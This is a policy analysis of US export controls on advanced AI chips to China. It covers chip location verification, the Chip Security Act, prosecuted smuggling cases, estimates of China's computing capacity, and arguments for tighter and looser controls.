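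Sellers need to check American customers too. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. A domestic sale needs no export licence, but several of BIS's red flags expressly cover domestic customers, and a seller must not make the sale if it knows the buyer will export the chips illegally.

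### What a cloud operator can see

A cloud provider can learn a lot about a customer without reading the customer's data. It knows how many chips the customer has rented and for how long, the customer's payment details, and the internet addresses from which people log in. It can also measure electricity use and network traffic. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argues that providers could use this kind of information to oversee their largest AI customers while protecting confidentiality.

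The measurements also give some idea of what the chips are being used for. In a typical training run, thousands of chips stay near full power for weeks and exchange data with each other at regular intervals. A service that answers users' questions is busier during the day and sends small amounts of data to many outside addresses. But developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt problems and learn from the results, which looks like a mixture of the two. A tenant can also make the work harder to recognize by renting bare machines, on which the operator runs no software of its own, or by adding pointless traffic.

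None of these measurements shows what a model is for, so training a model to design missiles can look the same as training one to translate novels.

Under section 744.24, an operator doesn't need to understand the work of most tenants. An operator that relies on the exception for recommender systems does, and could ask the tenant to describe its system at the start and explain any big change in chip use. That is weaker than inspecting the software, but most customers wouldn't let an operator read their code.

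### Checking where a chip is

A chip can help prove its own location. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, so the time taken limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

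If a landmark in Seoul gets a correct answer after 1 millisecond, the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.001 ÷ 2 = 150 kilometres away. It can't be in China, because the nearest part of the Chinese coast is about 380 kilometres from Seoul and an answer from there would take at least about 2.5 milliseconds. It could still be in North Korea, whose border is about 40 kilometres away. Ruling that out would require an answer in under 0.3 milliseconds.

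The real distance is usually much shorter than the limit. Light travels about a third slower in optical fibre than in a vacuum, cables rarely run straight, and the chip takes time to sign the number. Each millisecond of unexplained delay adds 150 kilometres to the limit, so a chip that is where its owner says it is can fail the test because of a slow connection. A slow reply is therefore a reason to investigate further. A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip isn't far away.

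A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to a location check but can't speed it up. To make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Seoul, someone would therefore have to extract its secret key and put the key in a computer near the landmark, so the check's reliability depends on how well the key is protected. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated this kind of location check on H100s.

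A chip that passes may still be working for a customer in Shanghai. Location checks address smuggling and do nothing about rentals, so the government needs other methods as well:

- **Tamper evidence.** A seal on a server shows that someone has opened it, and a chip can erase its key if someone tries to get at it. A seal helps only if an inspector comes to look.
- **Usage reports.** A chip or server can send signed records of how long it has run and which other chips it is connected to. Such records could expose a tenant that rents more than it admits, but customers may regard them as business secrets.
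- **Hidden trackers.** Reuters reported in August 2025 that U.S. authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in some server shipments. This works for a few suspicious deliveries and ends when someone finds the device.
- **Site inspections.** An inspector doesn't have to check every server. If 5 percent of them are missing, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the missing ones.

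The inspector has to choose the sample, arrive at short notice and check that each server is real. In one of the cases below, prosecutors allege that smugglers set up dummy servers for inspectors to count. Requiring each server to sign a random number would expose a dummy immediately.

### The Chip Security Act

BIS doesn't generally require location checks. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Secretary require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent to foreign countries. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March, which would give Commerce a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The mechanism would have to allow, "to the maximum extent practicable", reliable checks on whether anyone had diverted the chips.

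A location check is only one way to comply with the Chip Security Act. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also accepts periodic site audits, periodic certificates from an American company that keeps secure control of the chips, and other mechanisms that the Secretary of Commerce approves, so Commerce could satisfy the bill without putting anything new on a chip. Advocates often describe the bill as a location-tracking requirement. Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes it this way, and adds that chipmakers would have to report possible diversion and that Commerce would study further methods.

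Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an operator could borrow or move servers before the auditors came. Commerce could fix this weakness by requiring audits at short notice.

The Chip Security Act has moved quickly this year. The House committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March, a week after the indictment of a server company's co-founder, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July, Sen. Banks's office expected it to join the Senate's annual defence bill (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the negotiated text of the defence bill, released on 8 December, includes the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act, which deals with chipmaking equipment. Both chambers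 still had to vote on the final text.

#### The chipmakers' objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, told Congress in March that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is believable because the physics is simple, but protecting the keys on millions of chips is harder than demonstrating the check on a few.

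Security is a better objection to location checks than feasibility. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location features could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that location checks protect privacy and don't give the government a surveillance tool.

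The risk depends largely on the design. A chip that only signs a random number doesn't have to accept outside commands or reveal its owner's data. A remote off switch would be much more dangerous, and the location check doesn't need one. Any new code can still contain mistakes, so Commerce should publish the design and let outside researchers attack it before making it compulsory.

#### China's objection

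On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back door" risks in its H20 chip, meaning hidden ways for outsiders to control it or take data from it. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors, and its security chief wrote that they should never have any.

The accusation suits China's government, which has its own reasons to steer buyers towards Huawei, but American companies may still lose sales over it. A buyer in Riyadh or Jakarta can test what a chip does today, but can't rule out that a later software update will add new functions. Publishing the designs and letting owners refuse updates would reassure these buyers more than promises from Nvidia or the U.S. government.

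### The cases

Prosecutors have brought a series of smuggling cases since 2025. The cases are useful evidence of how diversion works, although many details are still allegations.

| Case | Goods | Route or method | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, November 2025 | 400 A100s exported; H100s and H200s stopped | Tampa "realtor" company, then Malaysia and Thailand | Charges against four people |
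| Texas, December 2025 | H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million | False labels and paperwork, and a Hong Kong logistics company | A businessman and his company pleaded guilty; two other men pleaded not guilty |
| New York, March 2026 | Servers worth about $2.5 billion | False documents and dummy servers | One guilty plea; new charges in December |
| Thailand, March 2026 | Chips worth millions of dollars | California to China through Thailand | Charges against three people |
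| California, October 2026 | Servers worth over $300 million | Alleged smuggling to China | Arrest of a company owner |

The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* identifies the Florida defendants as two Americans and two Chinese nationals living in the United States. They allegedly bought chips through a company called Janford Realtor, which prosecutors say never took part in a property deal. An order for hundreds of AI processors does not fit a property company's business, so a seller that had asked what the company did would have had a reason to stop the sale.

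The Texas case, Operation Gatekeeper, produced a conviction. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Shutdown of Major China Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) describes false statements about the shipments' contents and destination. The government seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The department made the announcement on the day President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China, and The Wire China notes that many of the smuggled chips were H200s. Smuggling them remained illegal, but the timing made it harder to explain why the chips were dangerous.

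The New York case is the largest. In March the Department of Justice accused Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun of conspiring to sell billions of dollars' worth of servers to buyers in China. Liaw co-founded the server company Supermicro. Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* reports that agents arrested Liaw and Sun while Chang remained a fugitive. Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiring to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026).

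This case is also the most worrying for a system that relies on companies to check their customers, because red flags are useless if the executive who should act on them is helping the buyer. Checks by people who work outside the sales department and can stop an order matter more here than another certificate from the customer.

The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes the smaller Thailand case, which involved an attempt to buy chips from a California hardware company. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* identifies the model on one purchase order as a Supermicro server and notes that the indictment doesn't charge Supermicro. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the October arrest.

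Public accounts describe the routes in more detail than how investigators found them. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes companies that looked legitimate, transit points in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods, along with an inspection involving 2,107 servers. These cases may be similar because this is the usual method, or only because it is the one investigators know how to catch.

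### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a data-centre company based in Singapore. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that it had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products and that U.S. officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get around the controls. Megaspeed said at the time that it complied with the law.

The allegations became more specific on 8 December 2026, when the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced a new version of the New York indictment that adds Shuwei Shao, a Chinese electronics executive. ABC15's *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that the indictment accuses Shao of conspiring to divert servers to China on Megaspeed's behalf. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send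 Nvidia servers* (2026) puts the number at more than 1,000 and lists the same three conspiracy counts against Shao, Liaw and Chang.

*DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) presents the charges as an addition to the earlier allegations about Supermicro's servers. An indictment means a grand jury found enough evidence to bring charges. No court has found that Shao diverted the servers or that Megaspeed asked him to, and Megaspeed isn't one of the three defendants. But an exporter with an order from Megaspeed doesn't need to wait for a verdict, because public charges of this kind are an obvious red flag.

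### Penalties

A person who wilfully violates ECRA faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. BIS can also impose civil penalties of up to $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It can bar a violator from receiving or exporting U.S. goods as well, which may be worse than a fine for a company that depends on Nvidia.

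Sentences can be far below the maximum. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that a federal court in California sentenced a man in June to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China. One case doesn't establish a pattern, because sentences depend on the defendant's role and the value of the goods. But a middleman who expects to earn millions may accept the risk of a sentence that short.

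Fines can reach twice the value of a sale, which gives large companies a good reason to pay for proper checks. In July 2025 Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay over $140 million for sales to a Chinese military university that had used another name. Fines do little to deter shell companies that have no money to pay them.

### BIS's resources

Congress gave BIS about $235 million for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, to cover licensing and enforcement for every kind of good under the EAR. Nvidia takes in that amount in under five hours, based on revenue of $115.8 billion in its latest reported quarter. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) also contrasts the growing list of cases with BIS's small budget.

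BIS's export control officers work at U.S. embassies and consulates and visit foreign buyers. BIS had only about a dozen of them in 2025, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. Four of the five countries that BIS added in November 2026 are in that officer's area. BIS had approved 879,000 chips for China by May. At eight chips per server, that is about 110,000 servers. An officer who checked 100 servers every working day would need more than four years to check them all.

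Licensing staff are under pressure too. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of applications were stuck in a backlog at BIS, which had handled about 38,000 in the 2023 fiscal year, in an average of 38 days. The November rule adds applications for the five countries and for foreign data centres, some of which need a decision by 17 February 2027.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS hasn't published its evidence about diversion in each of the five countries. Without that evidence, outsiders can't judge whether new licences will help more than better enforcement of the old rules. A licence requirement usefully gives BIS the buyer's name before the chips leave, but if nobody has time to visit the buyer, BIS knows only what the applicant reported.

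### How violations stay hidden

Enforcement can fail in several ways, and each leaves different traces.

| Failure | Signs at the time of sale | Signs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Shell company | Recent registration, a virtual office, managers who also work for a listed company | The company closes or stops answering, and a similar one places the next order |
| False end user | An order too big for the business, or a building without enough power | The servers never go online, or a repair request comes from somewhere else |
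| Change of use after delivery | Possibly none | A new tenant, new payment details or a sudden change in how the chips run |
| Split rentals | Each contract is below the threshold | The same payer or engineers appear at several providers |

Sellers have the best chance of stopping shell companies and false end users because they can spot the warning signs before the chips ship. Repair requests can also expose diversion later. BIS treats a request to service equipment with a doubtful licence history as a red flag, so a server builder should check the equipment's serial number and location before sending a spare part.

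A change of use can happen even when the original seller did everything right. Morrison Foerster advises data-centre operators to review their customer checks and contracts in response to the November rule. A sensible contract would require tenants to report any change of owner and let the operator suspend those that refuse. When a customer splits its rentals among several operators, even a careful operator sees only its own share of the computing. BIS could add the shares together if it asked providers to report large Chinese-owned tenants below the threshold, but it would need staff to read the reports.

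Employees can often see what inspectors miss, because someone had to build the dummy servers and someone in a data centre usually knows who its biggest tenant is. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Sen. Warner's office, describes a bill to create a programme at BIS that would give whistleblowers an incentive to report illegal exports. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May. The programme is probably the cheapest improvement available, because a good tip can send one of BIS's few officers to the right warehouse.

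## Judging whether the restrictions work

People who say the controls are working can mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Measure | What the measure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers have less computing power | Estimates of the chips they own and rent | How many they would have bought without controls |
| American models are further ahead | Scores on the same tests, or the months between equal scores | Whether chips, money or methods explain the gap |
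| The Chinese military uses fewer advanced chips | Tenders, contracts and seized goods | Purchases that nobody publishes |
| The United States has gained time | The date when China reaches a known capability | When it would have got there anyway |

Nobody can observe what would have happened if China had kept buying American chips freely after October 2022, so people can read the same facts in opposite ways. Huawei, for instance, makes more AI chips each year, but nobody can tell from sales figures whether the controls are the reason. Opponents say the controls gave Huawei a protected market, while supporters say Beijing was subsidising chipmakers long before 2022.

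Sudden policy changes come closest to an experiment on whether the restrictions work. Washington stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, cites Financial Times reporting that smugglers had moved over $1 billion of AI chips into China by July. Washington then allowed H20 sales again, but on 17 September China's internet regulator banned companies from buying the chip, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Rise and Fall of Nvidia’s Geopolitical Strategy*. Chinese buyers clearly wanted the chips, but Beijing wanted independence enough to refuse some of them. Neither episode is a clean test, because Nvidia's far stronger B200 was reaching the market at the same time.

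### How much computing China has

Analysts usually convert chips into "H100-equivalents" by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of Nvidia's H100. Aqib Zakaria used this unit to add up four sources in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a spring 2026 ChinaTalk newsletter article.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Company reports |
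| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Chipmakers' filings |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Press reports, indictments and a simulation |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Known projects, tenders and a simulation |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

The total is about a seventh of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide. The legal imports are mostly chips that Nvidia designed to fall below the American limits, and they include no H200s. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimated in November that only about 40,000 H200s had since entered mainland China under the new licences.

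The table's unit also understates how well equipped China is to serve customers, because it measures processing speed rather than memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a chip can run a model. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which equal only 224,000 H100s in processing speed but about 1.8 million in memory bandwidth (1.5 million × 4,000 ÷ 3,350).

#### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's estimate for smuggling is higher, at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be roughly a third of the computing power inside China. Epoch combined the results of two estimation methods to get this figure.

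Epoch estimated chip smuggling to China in two ways. It first listed every public allegation of diverted or missing chips in 2024 and 2025, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It cut that number to allow for false claims, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment matters most, since Epoch assumed that investigators and journalists had found between 10 and 80 percent of the trade. The other method started with the number of black-market sellers that reporters had found in China and how much each one sold.

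Some of the underlying cases are uncertain. Megaspeed's missing chips account for 111,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents, or about 39 percent. Grunewald notes that Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of them, although it didn't say how many it found in the additional warehouses it visited. Epoch's model allows that Megaspeed may have diverted none. More recently, The Information reported that a Megaspeed executive had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China, some of which may overlap with the cases already on the list. Megaspeed denies smuggling. A single case can change these estimates a lot, so the ranges are more informative than the medians.

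#### Rented chips

Rented capacity is the least certain part of China's total computing. Zakaria asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing serves companies based in China, and none would say. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) calculated that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding over 60 percent to China's computing, while Zakaria's figures imply about 57 percent.

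He doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data that far. A reader objected, correctly, that distance from China shouldn't matter much, since engineers can start a training run from anywhere as long as the chips are close to each other.

A second ChinaTalk article roughly supports the overall total. It started from how much computing China's AI companies would need for their models and users, and also reached about 2.8 million. The two authors say they worked independently, but the second admits to a lot of guessing, so the close match is partly luck.

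#### The forecast for 2027

In its most recent estimate, from October, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put Chinese companies' AI computing power at 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, with 24 percent rented abroad and 22 percent smuggled, according to a Korean news report, *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026). Before the November rule on remote access, IFP expected the total to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million rented.

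By those numbers, the rule could at most reduce China's total at the end of 2027 to 6 million H100-equivalents, about a third less than forecast but still well above the 2026 total. That assumes it ended every foreign rental and nothing replaced them. Even a very successful control would therefore only slow growth, and someone who looked only at the rising total would conclude that it had failed.

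### SemiAnalysis's figures

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, has published two larger numbers since November. On 12 November, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. On 4 December, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) repeated the figure in *No Red Flags* and published some of the evidence.

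The number of chips that a gigawatt can power depends on the type of chip. An H100 with its share of the server uses about 1.25 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would power 1.2 million H100s. A B200 uses about 1.8 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about 840,000 B200s, or 1.9 million H100-equivalents. IFP's share for smuggled chips works out to about 1 million. SemiAnalysis's figure is higher than the others, but not absurdly so. It comes from a model that the firm sells to subscribers, so it is hard for anyone else to check.

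The public part of the evidence is customs data. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that much of this gap has an innocent explanation, since China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it sent the server first. Many of the servers are also ordinary ones that need no licence. Prices are better evidence, because servers reaching China through Indonesia and Malaysia in 2026 cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers. The firm counts at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be about 220,000 chips.

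Epoch AI found a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

The second number concerns the cost of the November rule. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the December article, reports that the firm is tracking $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. This measures something different from the $11 billion of servers. It is an upper limit on what the industry has lost so far, since a delayed contract may go ahead with a licence, and an operator that loses a Chinese tenant may find a replacement.

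### The gap between the best models

Computing power matters mainly for what developers do with it. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by four to fourteen months since 2023, and by seven months on average. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible gap at up to nine months.

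Test scores are less consistent. On LMArena, a site where users choose between two anonymous answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese model fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index. But when the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025, the best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and cybersecurity tasks. Harder tasks are a better guide to the abilities that worry governments, because users' everyday questions are too easy to separate the best models. Both results are more than a year old.

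In July 2026, Moonshot said that its K3 model trailed Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was then about six weeks old, so the statement shows only that Moonshot was at least that far behind. Public comparisons can also leave out restricted American models such as Mythos 5.

Chinese AI models are closer to American ones than the gap in computing capacity would suggest. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), a study by the New York research firm Rhodium Group, puts American capacity at roughly six times what Chinese companies can use. If frontier developers use about five times as much computing for training each year, as Epoch AI has estimated, a sixfold gap equals about 13 months of growth. Chinese models are only seven to nine months behind. Published research, clever engineering and distillation probably account for much of the difference between the two figures.

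#### What Chinese developers say

Chinese developers mostly blame a lack of chips for holding them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip bans, not money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used most of the company's computing capacity and left little for research. This suggests that much of the controls' effect is indirect, because they force companies to choose between running experiments and serving paying users.

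The November rule seems to have made this worse. According to 정, Zhipu has had trouble developing GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release that month. Moonshot expects that losing foreign computing would lengthen the time between its major models from six months to more than a year. A delay that long would be much better evidence than any estimate of chip numbers, because anyone can check a release date.

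These companies have an incentive to complain of a chip shortage, since they want Beijing to let them import chips and a shortage excuses a weak model. But SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* independently reports that using Huawei's chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. On the other hand, Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-weight model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats that claim as still needing technical scrutiny.

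### Military use

There is far less evidence about whether the controls keep chips from the Chinese military, but researchers can read some public tenders. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found a contract to supply four A100s to a state-owned institute under China's industry ministry (*AI Chips Fact Sheet*, 2026). It also found a Shanghai Maritime University tender for two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely. Feith, a Hudson Institute fellow, cited a Reuters report in testimony to a Senate committee that two universities close to the Chinese military were among the buyers of Supermicro's servers (*AI and the American Dream*, 2026).

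The Carnegie Endowment (2026) counted at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that had tried to rent restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

A tender shows that someone wanted a chip but doesn't prove delivery, and a secret programme wouldn't publish its tenders. The quantities requested are still useful evidence, because smugglers can easily supply four A100s and no plausible level of enforcement would stop every sale of that size. The controls could halve China's total computing power and still leave most small military projects unaffected. They have a better chance of limiting military uses that need a frontier model or thousands of chips.

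### What the controls cost American companies

According to *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China* (Gordon, 2025), Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, called China a $50 billion opportunity in August 2025. That is less than six weeks of Nvidia's revenue at its latest quarterly rate.

The true loss is probably smaller, because Nvidia can't make enough chips to meet demand. IFP argues that factories could have used the capacity taken by Nvidia's China orders, which included 250,000 H200s, to make chips that American customers would almost certainly have bought. As long as that shortage lasts, a ban mostly changes who gets the chips. The argument fails if U.S. demand weakens. It also doesn't apply to older chips already in stock, such as the unsold H20s on which Nvidia lost billions.

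Operators outside China have lost business more directly. The day after the November rule took effect, the Emirati company Damac cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia, according to 정. Damac had reportedly been supplying Alibaba with Nvidia computing power.

### Huawei's growth

Huawei gains most when Nvidia loses Chinese customers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Analysts expect Chinese designers to take 90 percent of their home market, Tom's Hardware reports in *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

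Huawei's share of the Chinese market is a poor measure of its strength, because the U.S. and Chinese governments have both partly closed that market to Nvidia. Epoch expects Huawei's 2026 chips to provide as much computing power as 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, less than 4 percent of the 23 million H100-equivalents it expects from Nvidia. Huawei's best chip has about half the processing speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei partly makes up for this by wiring more chips together, up to 384 in one system, but it also has fewer chips than Nvidia. Cottier (2026) estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

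The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's chip output for now. Its chips have relied on memory that it stockpiled or smuggled from abroad, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei had to rely only on Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even smuggling in ten times China's domestic supply would raise that share to only about 11 percent in 2028.

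Huawei's output in 2027 will be a fairly clear test of the controls on memory and chipmaking equipment. If it grows quickly without foreign memory, the controls are delaying China much less than their supporters think.

### Allies and the five newly listed countries

The memory shortage depends on South Korean companies obeying American rules, and most of the controls that have worked best also depend on foreign cooperation. Feith's clearest example of success is the control on extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the most advanced chips. The Netherlands, home to the only company that makes the machines, has kept them out of China since 2019.

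Allies have been less willing to restrict older equipment. The American Action Forum observes that American controls have usually been stricter than those in Europe and Asia, so foreign suppliers fill the gap. Feith says Dutch and Japanese companies still sell China tools, parts and servicing. The MATCH Act would press these governments to adopt American limits and, if they refused, extend U.S. jurisdiction to more of their companies' products. That might work, but a government that feels bullied has less reason to report smugglers or accept the next restriction.

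Malaysia had tried to help by requiring a permit, since July 2025, to export or tranship advanced American AI chips. BIS still included it among the five countries it added in November, so Malaysian officials may wonder what they gained by helping.

Most of the visible effects so far are commercial. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and that Dell and Supermicro can't deliver servers that customers there have already ordered. Some operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans for related projects. Companies are pulling back much further than the rule requires, since BIS still allows licensed sales and exempts buyers with American parent companies. This should reduce diversion, but it also hurts data centres that never had a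 Chinese customer.

Nvidia had begun tightening its own controls before the rule. Downing (2026) reported on 9 November, in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, that the company was imposing a 51 percent non-Chinese quota on its overseas cloud partners and that the black-market price of a B300 rack had reached $2.8 million. Rising prices suggest that the restrictions are making chips scarcer. But Nvidia's quota, the smuggling investigations and expectations of a new rule all came at the same time, so nobody can attribute the increase to any one of them.

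### How the controls became bargaining chips

The U.S. can easily bargain away a control that BIS can lift by publishing a notice. China can bargain just as easily with its licences for rare earths, which American carmakers and weapons manufacturers need.

The pattern began with the H20 chip. After the April 2025 ban and other measures, China cut off shipments of rare earths and magnets. According to SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later said that resuming Nvidia's sales had been necessary to restart those shipments. The rule on listed companies' affiliates followed the same pattern that autumn. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) links China's latest extension of its side of that bargain directly to the trade talks.

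These deals restored supplies that factories needed, but they showed China that retaliation can reverse a control within months. Suspending a control so soon also makes its effect harder to measure.

The November rule broke the pattern, at least for now. Rhodium notes that the administration issued it days before President Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Rhodium still thinks that fear of Chinese retaliation and changing influence in the White House will most likely keep the administration from fully committing to either selling or restricting.

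### The case for tighter controls

Supporters of tighter controls start from the size of the American lead. Feith argues that computing is likely to decide the competition and is China's main weakness. He treats Chinese complaints and smuggling as signs that the controls are "biting", since buyers have little reason to pay smugglers for what they can buy legally. Epoch's price evidence is consistent with this, as smuggled servers sell for perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

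Licence applications provide better evidence. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China. If these were all H200s, they would add more computing power than ChinaTalk estimates China has in total. Some applicants surely asked for more than they expected to sell, but legal demand near that level would far exceed the smuggling. The 879,000 chips that BIS approved would provide about as much computing power as all the chips Huawei makes in 2026. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

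Supporters also deny that controls created China's drive for self-reliance. Feith points out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric cars without comparable American export controls.

Opponents have a good reply to part of this. Huang called export control a failure in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Export control was a failure*), and if smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's computing, the controls have leaked. Tightening the chip rules again may also miss where China gains most. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models take less computing to deploy, so Chinese factories can collect valuable industrial data without the best chips. The American Action Forum warns that Western controls during the Cold War delayed the Soviets' access to technology but didn't prevent it.

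The leaks are at least as much a reason to enforce the restrictions as to drop them, and enforcement is improving. Rhodium reports that BIS put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List on 23 November. According to 정, the government plans to have 20 export control officers abroad by the end of 2026, up from 8 a year earlier, and 65 by the end of 2027 if Congress funds them.

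### The case for looser controls

Patel and colleagues, who are among the most thoughtful opponents, favour strict limits on chipmaking equipment but would let Chinese companies rent American chips outside China. American companies would earn the money, and the U.S. government could see what Chinese developers are doing and cut them off almost instantly. American start-ups also benefit from the open models that Chinese developers release. Renting would keep China more dependent than selling it H200s would, because the customer never owns the hardware.

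The claim about monitoring is weaker than it sounds. No general rule requires cloud companies to identify these customers, and a developer can download its finished weights before anyone cuts off its access. The proposal would be much more attractive if Congress first required providers to report their large Chinese customers.

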